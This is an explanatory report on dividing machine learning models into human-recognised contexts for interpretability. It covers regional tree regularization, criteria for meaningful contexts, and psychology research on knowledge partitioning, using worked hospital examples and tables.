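# Dividing machine learning models into contexts that people recognise

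## The proposal, its terms and its argument

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. It might predict from a patient's measurements whether the patient will need a ventilator. In a neural network, the function is a long chain of multiplications and simple non-linear steps, and even a modest network has thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody can see from those numbers why the model predicts that one patient will need a ventilator and another won't. Researchers who want doctors or judges to be able to check such a model therefore look for a shorter description of its behaviour, such as a handful of rules.

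One proposal is to replace the single description of a model with a separate one for each kind of situation that people in the field already distinguish. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, give the example of intensive care, where a specialist may already think of patients in the surgical unit as different from patients in the cardiac unit. They train a network so that a short description fits it within each group. They argue that dividing the model this way makes it easier to understand, and they call the choice of groups "a good opportunity to inject human beliefs into training the model".

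### Global, local and regional explanation

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour on all the inputs that its users care about. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that an explanation simple enough to understand is unlikely to be faithful to the model everywhere. If a hospital required the explanation to agree with the network on 95% of patients, for example, any explanation that accurate might be too long to follow.

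A local explanation deals with one prediction. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour close to that case and reports the weights. LIME's developers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), later described a limitation of this approach in *Nothing Else Matters*. They show a LIME explanation for a person whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000. The weights give some insight into that prediction, but a reader cannot tell whether they also hold for the next person, because nothing indicates how far from the original case they apply. Collecting many local explanations does not help much. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, object that LIME's summary of a whole model leaves unclear which local explanation applies to which part of the inputs.

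Local methods can also include rules that don't apply to the input being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this with a model in which feature 6 acts as a switch. The output depends only on features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and only on features 3 and 4 when it is positive. Local Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all subsets of the others. When feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 don't affect the prediction, but they generally still receive some credit. This happens because the average includes subsets that leave out feature 6. For those subsets, the calculation lets feature 6 take either sign, so the unused rule contributes in proportion to the probability that feature 6 is positive. The problem remains even when the Shapley values are computed exactly and the features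 are statistically independent.

Global and local explanations differ only in the set of inputs they cover. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a model of low complexity that approximates the original well on a chosen set of inputs. The explanation is global if that set contains everything relevant to the task, and local if it is a small ball around one input. A regional explanation covers a set in between, such as all surgical patients, and describes every prediction in it.

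In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) define the regions as a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possible input. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on regional regularization, allow regions to overlap or leave gaps. With a single region the explanation is global, and with one region per data point it is as local as it can be. Ribeiro and colleagues note the problem with that extreme, which is that a rule so specific that only one example meets it is perfectly precise but useless.

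Wu and colleagues illustrated the three cases with a toy problem that has two input features, where the true boundary between the classes changes abruptly once the first feature passes 0.4. When they pushed a network towards global simplicity, it learned the wrong boundary. When they made the regions as small as possible, the boundary was simple around each point but varied wildly between neighbours. When they used two regions and placed the division at 0.4, exactly where the true boundary changes, the network recovered that boundary. The number of regions a model needs also depends on its behaviour. Herbinger and colleagues found that their method works best when the effects of features change abruptly, and that smooth change may require many regions.

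A region is any set of possible inputs, such as one defined by a rule or a clustering algorithm. From here on, "context" means a kind of situation that people in a domain already recognise and can name, such as "cardiac surgery patient". Only some regions match a context. Wu and colleagues consider the match essential because readers will otherwise be confused about when each explanation applies.

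### Simulability, trees and fidelity

"Easy to understand" needs a more precise definition before anyone can test it. The usual one in this literature comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which says that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation that produces the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton calls this property "simulatability". Others call it "simulability", and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) records both terms. For an explanation of a model, the person works from the explanation instead of the parameters.

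Simulability is a property of particular models, not of whole families of models. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a person can't follow any of them once it is large enough. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same warning about rules. Each rule may be simple, but with enough of them nobody can work out the decision in their head.

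A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. The reader starts at the top (the root), answers a question such as "is the respiration rate above 30?", follows the matching branch to the next question, and continues until reaching a leaf, which holds the prediction. CART, a common algorithm for building trees, tries the possible cut-off values of the input features and scores each split by how mixed the resulting groups are. The usual score, Gini impurity, is zero when everyone in a group has the same outcome and, with two outcomes, highest when the group is evenly split. CART keeps the split with the lowest impurity and repeats this within each new group.

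Researchers can fit a tree to real outcomes and use it as the predictive model, or they can fit it to a network's predictions. In the second case it is a surrogate tree, a small model that people read to learn what the network does. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the network, a definition that Wu and colleagues take from Craven and Shavlik's 1996 work. Fidelity does not measure accuracy, so a surrogate tree that reproduces every output of a bad network, including its mistakes, has a fidelity of 100%.

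Wu and colleagues measure how hard a tree is to follow by its average path length (APL), the mean number of tests between the root and the prediction over a set of inputs. Lipton had pointed out that simulability could mean either the tree's total size or the length of the path one case takes through it, and that the size can grow much faster. Wu and colleagues choose path length because a person simulating a prediction only has to carry out the tests on that path. Counting all the nodes would penalise a tree that reaches a prediction for most patients in two tests but needs a long branch for a few unusual ones.

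### Regularization and mixtures of experts

Training usually means adjusting the parameters until the prediction errors on the training examples are as small as possible. Regularization adds a second cost:

total cost = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is a number that grows with some unwanted property of the model, and the engineer sets λ to determine how much extra error to accept for a lower penalty. A common penalty is the size of the parameters, which discourages the network from fitting noise in the data. A deep network typically has many parameter settings with similar accuracy, so a penalty can steer training towards one that also has some other desired property. Wu and colleagues use the APL of a surrogate tree as the penalty, first for the network as a whole and then region by region.

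A different approach builds the division into the model itself. A mixture of experts consists of several sub-models, called experts, and a gate that looks at the input and decides how much weight each expert gets:

output(x) = g₁(x) · f₁(x) + g₂(x) · f₂(x) + … + gₖ(x) · fₖ(x)

Here x is the input, each f is the output of one expert, and each g is the weight that the gate assigns to that expert. In the basic version, the weights are never negative and add up to one. A soft gate may give one expert 0.7 and another 0.3, blending their outputs. A hard gate gives one expert the whole weight, which divides the inputs into regions with a separate model in each. The switch model of Amoukou and Brunel has this form, with two linear experts and a gate that depends only on the sign of feature 6.

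The experts in this formula are pieces of software, and this report calls human experts domain specialists. A regional explanation divides only the description of a model, unlike a mixture, which divides the model itself. Wu and colleagues keep one network with one set of parameters for all regions and describe it with a separate tree for each region.

### A hospital with two units

Suppose a hospital has a surgical unit and a medical unit of equal size, and a network that predicts who will need a ventilator. The network predicts yes for surgical patients exactly when their blood oxygen is low, and for medical patients exactly when their breathing is fast. In each unit, half the patients have low oxygen, half have fast breathing, and the two are unrelated.

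A single faithful tree first tests which unit the patient is in, then tests oxygen on the surgical branch and breathing on the medical branch. Every patient goes through two tests, so the APL is 2. No faithful tree can have a lower APL, because no single test determines the prediction for any patient. For example, low oxygen leads to a yes in the surgical unit but does not affect the prediction in the medical unit.

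If the hospital limits the tree to one test, fidelity falls. A tree that tests only oxygen agrees with the network on all surgical patients and, by chance, on half of the medical ones, for 75% agreement overall. A tree that tests only breathing does equally well, and one that tests only the unit does worse.

When each unit has its own tree, the surgical tree splits on oxygen and the medical tree splits on breathing. Both trees have an APL of 1 and a fidelity of 100%.

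| Explanation | Tests per patient | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| One tree for the hospital, two tests deep | 2 | 100% |
| One tree for the hospital, one test deep | 1 | 75% |
| One tree per unit | 1 | 100% |

To get the gain in the last row, the reader, instead of the tree, must now deal with the question about the unit by picking the right tree before starting. A nurse on the surgical ward does this without noticing. If the trees were labelled "cluster 1" and "cluster 2", the reader would have to work out the cluster first, and that could take longer than the test it replaced.

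Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on the sum of the regional path lengths is essentially the same as a penalty on one global tree whose first test splits by region, provided the regions hold equal amounts of data and do not overlap. In the hospital example, the big tree's APL is 1, for the question about the unit, plus the average of the two smaller APLs, so the big tree's APL and that average fall together. They add that a global tree's APL overstates the path length inside any single region, so when they compare methods, they fit regional trees to the globally trained network too and measure those instead of a global tree.

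### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for dividing a model into contexts has five premises and two conclusions. The first three premises concern understanding.

1. Behaviour too complex for one short, faithful explanation has short, faithful explanations region by region. Wu and colleagues state this openly as an assumption: even the most complex decision boundaries break up into simpler regional ones, each of which a small tree can approximate.
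2. People can tell which region a case is in, and they can use several short explanations. Wu and colleagues appeal here to cognitive science, and in particular to a 2018 paper by Miller, for the view that people build context-dependent models of the world and do not expect one rule to hold in all circumstances.
3. The contexts that people name match the places where the model's rule changes, or training can make them match. In the invented hospital they match because the example says so.

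Therefore, dividing a model into contexts helps people understand it. The second conclusion needs two more premises.

4. A choice of regions states something about the domain. Whoever separates surgical from medical patients is claiming at least that the two groups may need different rules, and that a simple rule might do within each.
5. Training responds to that statement, so that a network trained with the division differs from one trained without it in a way that reflects the claim.

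Therefore, people can inject beliefs into a model by choosing its regions.

Either conclusion could hold without the other. Lakkaraju and Caruana start from a finished model and let a user ask how it behaves for different groups, such as patients over 50 and patients under 30. Their method returns a set of if-then rules for each group. The user may understand the model better, but the method adds no belief to the model, because its parameters don't change. Conversely, a division could change what a network learns even if nobody read the trees.

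## What counts as a context that people recognise

A hospital could group its patients by ward, age, day of arrival or the last digit of their record number. Each grouping gives a set of regions, and an engineer could fit a surrogate tree to the network in each. But a nurse would learn little from a tree for patients whose record number ends in 7. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing patients into surgical and non-surgical, which is easy to recognise, but less obvious groupings need a definition.

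### Three tests

A region counts as a context if it passes three tests:

- Naming: people who work in the domain had a name for it before anyone built the model.
- Sorting: a person can tell whether a case belongs to it from the information they have when they need the explanation.
- Expectation: people expect a different rule to hold inside it than outside it.

The record-number groups pass the sorting test, because anyone can read a digit, and fail the other two.

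A familiar name matters because people already know something about what it refers to. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of how people explain things to each other, describes experiments by Prasada and Dillingham. Participants thought that an animal's kind was a better explanation for properties like a queen bee's stinger, which it has because it is a bee, than for properties like a painted mark, which it has because a beekeeper put one there. Similarly, "cardiac surgery patient" gives a doctor some idea of why the patients in the group resemble each other, while "Cluster 4" does not.

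Whether a context passes the sorting test depends on when the reader needs the answer. A doctor can see from the chart that a patient has just come out of surgery. Every doctor can also name the situation "patient who will develop an infection" and would treat it differently, but nobody can sort patients into it in advance. Wu and colleagues suggest that doctors may use different models for patients at different predicted levels of risk, which raises a similar problem. If software predicts the risk, the reader needs the output of a second model to know which explanation of the first one to read.

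The expectation test only checks what people believe. Doctors may expect a different rule for surgical patients even when the network applies the same rule to everyone. A separate premise of the argument is that the contexts match the places where the network's rule changes, and checking it requires examining the network.

The results of all three tests depend on the audience. A distinction that a cardiologist makes every day may mean nothing to a patient. Miller warns that the people who understand a decision-making model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps lay users, which is a reason to run the tests with the eventual readers rather than the engineers.

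### Inputs, features and parameters

Training data for a hospital model can be laid out as a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. A context corresponds to a set of rows, and a feature group, such as all the blood tests, corresponds to a set of columns. An engineer can also divide the model's parameters by building the model from parts that each have their own.

An engineer can divide the rows, columns and parameters separately. Regional regularization divides only the rows. Suppose another model adds the outputs of two experts, one that reads blood tests and one that reads heart rate and breathing. That model divides the columns and the parameters but not the rows, because both experts handle every patient. The switch model of Amoukou and Brunel divides all three, since each half of the inputs has its own expert and its own pair of features.

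Several terms in this literature are easy to confuse with contexts:

| Term | What it divides | Hospital example | Why it may not be a context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Inputs | Patients with similar measurements | Nobody may have a name for the group |
| Regime | Inputs or time | Patients for whom only oxygen matters | People may not know where the rule changes |
| Expert | Parameters | A sub-model with its own weights | It may handle unrelated kinds of patient |
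| Feature group | Features | All the blood tests | Every patient has these features |
| Concept | Nothing: it describes an input | Fast breathing | People may expect the same rule with or without it |

Concepts need the most care to tell apart from contexts, because they have names too. In *Meaningful Models*, Condry (2016) defines a concept as a symbol paired with a set of features, so that "dog" stands for something furry with two ears, four legs and a tail. He adds that a symbol's meaning depends on its context. "Heading" means "going" in "I'm heading to the store" but not in "I'm heading the soccer ball". Similarly, in the invented hospital with two units, fast breathing is the concept and the unit is the context. Fast breathing leads to a yes in the medical unit but makes no difference in the surgical unit.

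Some attributes are also contexts that people recognise. Pregnancy may be one column among hundreds in a patient's record, but it passes all three tests, since doctors have a name for it, can diagnose it and prescribe differently because of it.

### Hard cases

Care units look like the clearest case because they have names, the admission record gives the patient's unit, and Wu and colleagues say that intensive-care doctors do not expect the same treatment rules for different categories of patient. However, a patient's bed may not match the reason for admission. If the medical unit is full and a patient with pneumonia spends the night in a surgical bed, the record lists the patient as surgical while every doctor on the ward thinks of the patient as medical. The sorting test is easy to apply by bed, but doctors' expectations about treatment depend on the reason for admission. An engineer who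 defines the context by the ward column will assign this patient to the wrong tree.

A severity score combines several measurements into one number for how ill a patient is. Suppose an engineer divides patients into three bands by cutting the score one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread) below and above its mean. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, patients who score above 9 are in the high band. This cut-off comes from the sample rather than from medicine, even though doctors do talk about "severely ill" patients and can read the score off the chart. At a second hospital with sicker patients, where the mean is 9 and the spread is the same, the high band starts above 12. A patient who scores 10 is then in the high band at the first hospital and the middle band at the second, despite being equally ill. There is also little obvious reason to expect the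 rule to change between 9 and 10. Thresholds that doctors already use to make decisions would be better candidates for contexts. The bands are also uneven. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of patients fall in the middle band, so most readers will need the same tree.

Groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, usually make worse contexts. The algorithm places k points called centres among the data, assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Nobody had a name for these groups beforehand, and sorting a new patient into one by hand is impractical. With 20 measurements and five clusters, the reader has to work out 100 differences to choose a tree that may take only three or four questions to follow. Software can do the sorting, but then the reader can't easily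 tell whether a slightly different patient would get the same tree. Wu and colleagues criticise local explanations for the same reason.

A specialist could look at the typical members of a cluster and call it "older patients with failing kidneys". That name is only useful if people who apply it pick out the same patients as the algorithm does. To check, the engineer could give the name and a set of records to other specialists and count how often their sorting agrees with the clusters. Wu and colleagues mention interactive clustering methods as an alternative to having domain specialists fix the regions in advance, and the same check would show whether the resulting clusters were contexts that people recognise.

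Contexts can overlap even when each one passes every test. A patient who has had heart surgery, for example, is both a surgical patient and a cardiac patient. Wu and colleagues' paper on regional regularization allows overlap, but their longer paper describes "a partitioning of the input space", which normally rules it out. The regional regularization paper also allows gaps between contexts, which would leave some patients with no tree.

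When all the trees describe the same network, overlapping contexts don't create a real conflict between rules. The network gives one prediction per patient, so if two trees disagree about a patient, at least one of them misdescribes the network. Such disagreements can be common even when both trees look accurate. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 surgical and 1,000 cardiac patients, 200 patients are in both groups, and each tree has 95% fidelity. Each tree is then wrong about 50 patients. If all those errors fall on different patients in the overlap, the trees contradict each other for 100 of the 200. Measuring fidelity separately in the overlap or making "cardiac surgery patient" its own context would reveal the problem. If each context has its own model, rather than its own description of a shared one, the predictions themselves can conflict, and someone has to decide which to use.

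### What Miller's review supports

The case for contexts also depends on the psychological premise that people expect different rules in different circumstances. Wu and colleagues support this premise by citing a 2018 version of Miller's review.

Miller calls explanations "contextual", but by context he means the question and the person asking it. The four findings he highlights are that people explain why one thing happened instead of another, select one or two causes from many, prefer causes to probabilities, and fit explanations to what they think the listener believes. He quotes an example from the philosopher Hanson about a death on the road. A physician attributes it to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. These are four explanations of a single case for four audiences. Wu and colleagues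 need a single audience to expect different rules for different kinds of case, and none of the four findings shows that people do.

Some of the research Miller reviews suggests the opposite. He reports arguments that people value a cause less when it holds only in specific situations than when it holds in many. He also describes an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which people learned to sort examples into categories. Those who had to explain the categories as they learned did better than those who thought aloud on examples that fitted the general pattern, but worse on the exceptions. Having to explain seems to have pushed them towards one broad rule.

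The review's discussion of contrast offers better support. "Faulty seals" is a better answer to why the space shuttle Challenger exploded than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere". Both were necessary, but oxygen is present at every launch, so it does not distinguish this one. Chin-Parker and Cantelon found the same habit in the laboratory. People asked to explain why a robot belonged to a category concentrated on the features that set it apart, while people who only described the robot listed more features.

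A context can supply the group against which a patient is compared. Every patient on a cardiac ward has a heart problem, so heart disease does not explain why one needs a ventilator and another does not. A tree for that ward can leave out whatever its patients share. This is a reason to keep explanations within a context short, but it holds only when the reader compares patients in the same context. In the invented hospital, suppose a surgical patient and a medical patient both have low oxygen and slow breathing, and the network predicts yes for the surgical patient and no for the medical patient. A doctor who asks why has to read both trees, because neither tree contains the difference between the two patients.

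### Experiments on knowledge partitioning

Research on knowledge partitioning provides more direct evidence about context-dependent rules. Knowledge partitioning is the idea that people store what they know about a problem in separate parcels and use one without consulting the others. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experienced firefighters to predict how bushfires would spread. Fire tends to travel uphill and with the wind. The firefighters were usually accurate but made large errors when the wind blew downhill and the two influences opposed each other.

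In a second experiment, Lewandowsky and Kirsner labelled some fires as ones the crew had to bring under control and others as back-burns, which firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. The label makes no difference to the physics, but experts expected a back-burn to go uphill against the wind and an identical fire that had to be controlled to go downhill with the wind. Novices' predictions did not depend on the label.

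The habit has a sensible origin, because crews light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope tends to decide the direction, while most fires they have to control burn in strong winds. The label therefore usually indicates which rule applies, and it misleads only when the wind is unusual for that kind of fire. "Back-burn" passes the tests of naming, sorting and expectation, but a back-burn follows the same rule as any other fire in the same wind and on the same slope. Wu and colleagues say that specialists in fields like medicine have very good intuitions about how to divide the inputs, but the firefighters' example shows that intuitions based on experience can still be wrong about particular cases.

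Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang studied the problem in the laboratory in 2002 with people who were not firefighters. Participants learned a U-shaped relationship between wind speed and the speed of a fire. Most examples from the falling half carried one label, and most from the rising half carried the other. The researchers then tested each label across the whole range. With each label, people responded much like control participants who had learned only that label's half of the curve.

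Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, found a similar effect when people sorted rectangles into two categories. Each rectangle had a vertical bar, and the rectangles varied in height and in the position of the bar. On a graph of those two quantities, category A forms a diagonal band with category B on both sides, so a person needs one rule for each edge of the band. During training, rectangles near one edge had one colour and rectangles near the other edge had another. Half the rectangles of each colour belonged to each category, so people could tell from the colour which edge was relevant, but not which category the rectangle belonged to.

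Participants then classified new shapes in both colours. A shape beyond the upper edge of the band belongs to B, but someone who applies only the rule for the lower edge will call it A. Many participants classified the same shape differently depending on its colour. In this study and an earlier set of four experiments by the same pair, *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003), roughly a third of participants switched rules completely in the conditions where the effect appeared. A slightly larger group ignored the colour, and the strategies of the rest were unclear.

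Psychologists later repeated the task with other shapes and found fewer people who switched. Participants practised on 40 shapes in each of eight rounds and then sorted 60 shapes in both colours without feedback. Among the 100 who had learned the task well enough to analyse:

- 58 used both edges of the band whatever the colour
- 17 let the colour choose the rule in one of the two contexts
- 14 switched rules completely
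- 11 used a strategy that the analysis could not identify

The effect of colour also depended on how hard the task was. Colour had no measurable effect with plain rectangles that were easy to learn, but it did when the researchers made the task harder by tilting the rectangles and reversing the slope of the band. Even then, only three of the 13 people analysed switched completely. This fits the case for contexts reasonably well, because the proposal is meant for models too complicated for one short rule.

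Yang and Lee used a different task in *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*. People predicted the position of a target that moved along a sine wave, with a cue that either followed the movement or appeared at random. People learned well in both conditions. When the cue had followed the movement, some used it to guide their later predictions and others did not.

### A mixture of experts as a model of people

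Yang and Lewandowsky also compared two computer models of human categorization to see what kind of learning could produce these answers. ALCOVE, which stores examples and classifies a new shape by its similarity to them, could not reproduce the answers of people who had partitioned their knowledge. Those answers could be reproduced by ATRIUM, a mixture of experts that Erickson and Kruschke published in 1998, which combines stored examples with modules for rules. In the simulation, ATRIUM learned to associate a different rule with each colour, so the colour acted as the gate and the two edges of the band as the experts. In *Population of Linear Experts*, Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004) argued from experiments and simulations that partitioning is just as common when people learn continuous relationships.

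A good fit shows that a mixture of experts is one possible account of how people learn, and it counts against the particular alternative that failed. It does not show that people can name the boundaries they use. When Yang and Lewandowsky assigned colours to shapes at random, ATRIUM still divided the problem, but by where the shapes lay on the graph. Its gate used whatever cue made the task simpler. If people learn in the same way, some of their own divisions may also fail the naming test.

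### Several rules or contradictory ones

The experiments support both readings, though for different numbers of people. In the tasks with two category boundaries, most of the people whose strategies were clear learned both rules. Only some of them kept the rules so separate that a change of colour reversed their answer to the same problem. The firefighters did something similar with a distinction from their own work. People can therefore hold several rules and use a cue to select one, as the case for contexts requires. However, they learned those rules through practice and feedback, and nobody asked them to read a set of decision trees and predict a model's output.

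The contradictions matter for checking a model because a doctor may miss them. A doctor who reads the surgical tree with surgical patients in mind, and the medical tree with medical ones, may find both reasonable even if the network treats two physiologically identical patients differently for no good reason. A single tree that first splits by unit shows the two rules together, whereas with separate trees someone has to run the same patient through both to compare them.

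## Training a network to be simple in every region

A hospital can give its surgical ward a short, faithful decision tree only if the network follows a short rule for surgical patients. Ordinary training does not encourage this, so regional tree regularization adds a penalty that does. It builds on *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), which proposed global tree regularization, a method that uses a single tree for the whole network.

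### A penalty on the length of one tree

In the global method, a program regularly measures the network's complexity during training. It runs the network on a set of training examples and converts the outputs into yes-or-no answers. The CART algorithm fits a surrogate decision tree to those answers, and the program computes the tree's average path length (APL). Training adds this APL, multiplied by a weight λ, to the prediction error as a penalty.

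Networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the cost, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for the APL, because a tiny change usually has no effect on it. If the network gives a patient a 62% chance of needing a ventilator, a small adjustment might raise that to 62.01%. The prediction is still yes, so CART builds the same tree. Occasionally an adjustment moves a patient across the 50% line, CART picks different splits, and the APL jumps. In both cases, gradient descent has no useful direction to follow.

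Wu and colleagues get around this by training a second, much smaller network to estimate the APL from the main network's parameters. They call it a surrogate, but "APL predictor" is clearer, since the tree is a surrogate too. The estimate changes smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can use it. To train the predictor, the program collects many settings of the main network's parameters, fits a tree for each setting to find the true APL, and minimises

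sum over the collected settings of (true APL − predicted APL)²

together with a small penalty on the size of the predictor's own parameters. They also tried methods that need no gradient, but these were either too expensive or got stuck in poor solutions.

The first demonstration used 500 points scattered over a square, with a parabola separating two classes. It flipped 10% of the labels near the boundary so that a large network could easily fit the noise. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Strong penalties on parameter size produced a boundary that was far too simple and fitted badly. The tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, because each test in the tree compares one feature with one cut-off. Among models with an APL below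 5, the tree penalty gave the best AUC.

A second artificial task used sequences of 14 yes-or-no features, half of which were noise. The right answer was yes only when the first feature was on and a hidden process was in its first state. With a strong penalty, the surrogate tree shrank to three tests that matched this rule, and seven of ten runs from different starting parameters gave trees with the same structure. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely.

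On real data, the trees were much longer. Wu and colleagues trained networks that read a record step by step, using data from intensive-care patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), HIV patients and recorded speech. For sepsis and speech, the tree penalty raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 compared with penalties on parameter size, but the path lengths were 20 to 30. Few people would find a prediction that takes 20 tests easy to follow. Predicting mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88 required an average path length of 60. Wu and colleagues reduced this to 28 by combining the network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each hour to one of a few states, but the 28 tests describe only the network's contribution.

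### One tree for every region

The regional method measures the network's complexity separately in each region. In the invented hospital with a surgical and a medical unit, a round of training works like this:

1. The program runs the current network on the surgical patients and records its yes-or-no predictions.
2. CART fits a tree to the predictions for some of these patients.
3. The program uses the other surgical patients to prune the tree, which means cutting off any branch that does not improve its agreement with the network.
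4. It computes the tree's APL over the surgical patients.
5. It repeats the first four steps for the medical patients.
6. It stores the two APLs with the network's current parameters, and uses a collection of these records to train one APL predictor per unit.
7. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower the prediction error plus λ times a penalty computed from the two predicted APLs.

The program repeats the last step many times before it updates the predictors. When training ends, the trees that best match the network become the explanations that people read.

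The network uses the same parameters for both units, so a change that shortens the surgical tree may lengthen the medical one. The penalty therefore has to combine the two APLs into one number, and how it does so affects what the network learns.

### Why adding up the path lengths fails

The APLs can be combined by adding them or by taking their maximum. Suppose the surgical tree has an APL of 1 and the medical tree has an APL of 9. The table shows how two possible changes would affect the sum and the maximum.

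| Change to the network | Surgical APL | Medical APL | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| It predicts no for every surgical patient | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The medical rule gets one test shorter | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

If the network predicts no for every surgical patient, the surgical tree needs no tests. This lowers the sum by one, just as shortening the medical rule by one test would. The prediction error rises, but with a large λ the reduction in the sum can outweigh the extra errors, leaving the surgical ward with predictions that are simple to explain but useless.

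Wu and colleagues saw this happen in a toy problem with a simple boundary in one region and a more complex one in the other. They trained the network with the sum penalty from two different starting points, and each time one region ended up with the same prediction everywhere. When they penalised only the larger of the two APLs, training treated the regions more evenly. Their penalty is therefore

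penalty = the largest of the regional APLs

The paper calls this maximum an L0 norm, but the usual name is the L-infinity norm. "L0" normally refers to the number of nonzero entries.

The maximum protects regions that are already simple, but it penalises only the region with the highest APL. If one region has an APL of 9 and another has an APL of 8, the network has no incentive to simplify the second until the first falls to 8. The maximum also doesn't protect the region with the highest APL from being oversimplified. In the table's example, predicting no for every medical patient would lower the penalty from 9 to 1, and only the rise in prediction error discourages this.

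### Sharing the penalty with sparsemax

A plain maximum depends on one region at a time and switches abruptly when another region overtakes it. Wu and colleagues replace it with sparsemax, which turns a list of numbers into weights that add up to one. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every APL and replaces any negative result with zero:

weight of a region = the larger of (APL − τ) and 0

The threshold τ is set so that the weights add up to one. If three regions have APLs of 4, 3.6 and 1, and only the first two get any weight, then (4 − τ) + (3.6 − τ) = 1, so τ = 3.3. Their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The third region's APL is below 3.3, so its weight is 0, as assumed. If the penalty is the sum of each APL multiplied by its weight, it comes to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 3.88, close to the maximum APL of 4.

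When one region's APL exceeds all the others by at least one test, sparsemax gives that region all the weight. If the surgical unit has an APL of 1 and the medical unit has an APL of 9, the medical unit gets a weight of 1 and the surgical unit gets 0. As the medical tree becomes shorter, other regions can start to receive weight.

Softmax, a more common way of producing weights, never gives a region a weight of exactly zero. For the same three regions it would give about 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, so the network could still lower the penalty slightly by making the third region trivial. When Wu and colleagues tried softmax and other penalties that include every region, the regions with simple boundaries again collapsed to trivial predictions. Sparsemax avoided this, and on real data it performed better at low and medium path lengths.

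### Keeping the APL predictors accurate

If an APL predictor is wrong, training adjusts the network in the wrong direction. Errors are more likely with several regions, because a small change to the network can completely alter the pattern inside one of them. Wu and colleagues found that the regional predictors often failed at first and that repeated runs produced different solutions. Three changes made training more stable.

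The first change gives the predictors more examples to learn from. Old parameter settings are little help once the network has changed much, and there are too few recent ones. The program therefore mixes recent settings in random proportions, such as 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. It fits trees to the network with each mixed setting to find the true APL, and adds the result to the examples. The mixtures stay close to the network's recent parameters, where the predictors need to be accurate.

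Fixing the random seed ensures that the same network always gives the same tree. To save time, common versions of CART examine only a random selection of the features at each split. Without a fixed seed, two runs on identical predictions can therefore produce trees with different APLs, and no predictor could learn this difference.

Pruning deals with a similar ambiguity. A tree can test whether a patient's breathing is fast and then predict yes on both branches. The test changes only the APL, and pruning removes it. Wu and colleagues give separate error figures for the other two changes, but not for pruning. The figures below are squared differences between predicted and true APLs over 500 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

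| Training of the predictor | Mean squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixed settings | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixed settings | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random choice of features in trees | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Fixed random seed | 0.024 | 0.371 |

Each change cuts the mean error by a factor of four or five. The largest error with mixed settings corresponds to a little over half a test, which is small compared with a tree of eight or nine tests.

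The learning rate also had to be low, so that each training step changed the parameters only a little. In an artificial problem with 25 regions, large steps made the APLs swing between high and low values until the network gave a trivial answer. Without the mixed settings, the network ended up the same as one trained with no penalty.

### Five rectangles

Wu and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test whether knowing the regions helps when examples are scarce. Five rectangles, each 1 wide and 0.5 high, stand side by side. The first three are centred at a height of 0.4 and the last two at 0.6. The network has to learn the shape from 250 points, 5% of them mislabelled, and is then tested on a dense set of correctly labelled points. The regional method receives the horizontal extent of each rectangle as a region.

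| Penalty during training | Test accuracy | Mean APL over the regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| Size of parameters (L2) | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| Global tree | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, maximum | 0.931 | 8.2 |

The regional method with the maximum was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the global method, but its trees needed about two more tests. As the global penalty grew stronger, the boundary changed quickly from a complicated shape to a single straight cut, which missed the step between the third and fourth rectangles.

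Most of this gain came from supplying the regions rather than from using the maximum. Even the sum penalty reached 0.917, and replacing it with the maximum added only 1.4 points. The regions happened to be ideal, because the rule changes exactly at one of their borders. The experiment shows that training can make good use of a correct division, which the argument for injecting beliefs requires, but it can't show how a mistaken one would affect the results.

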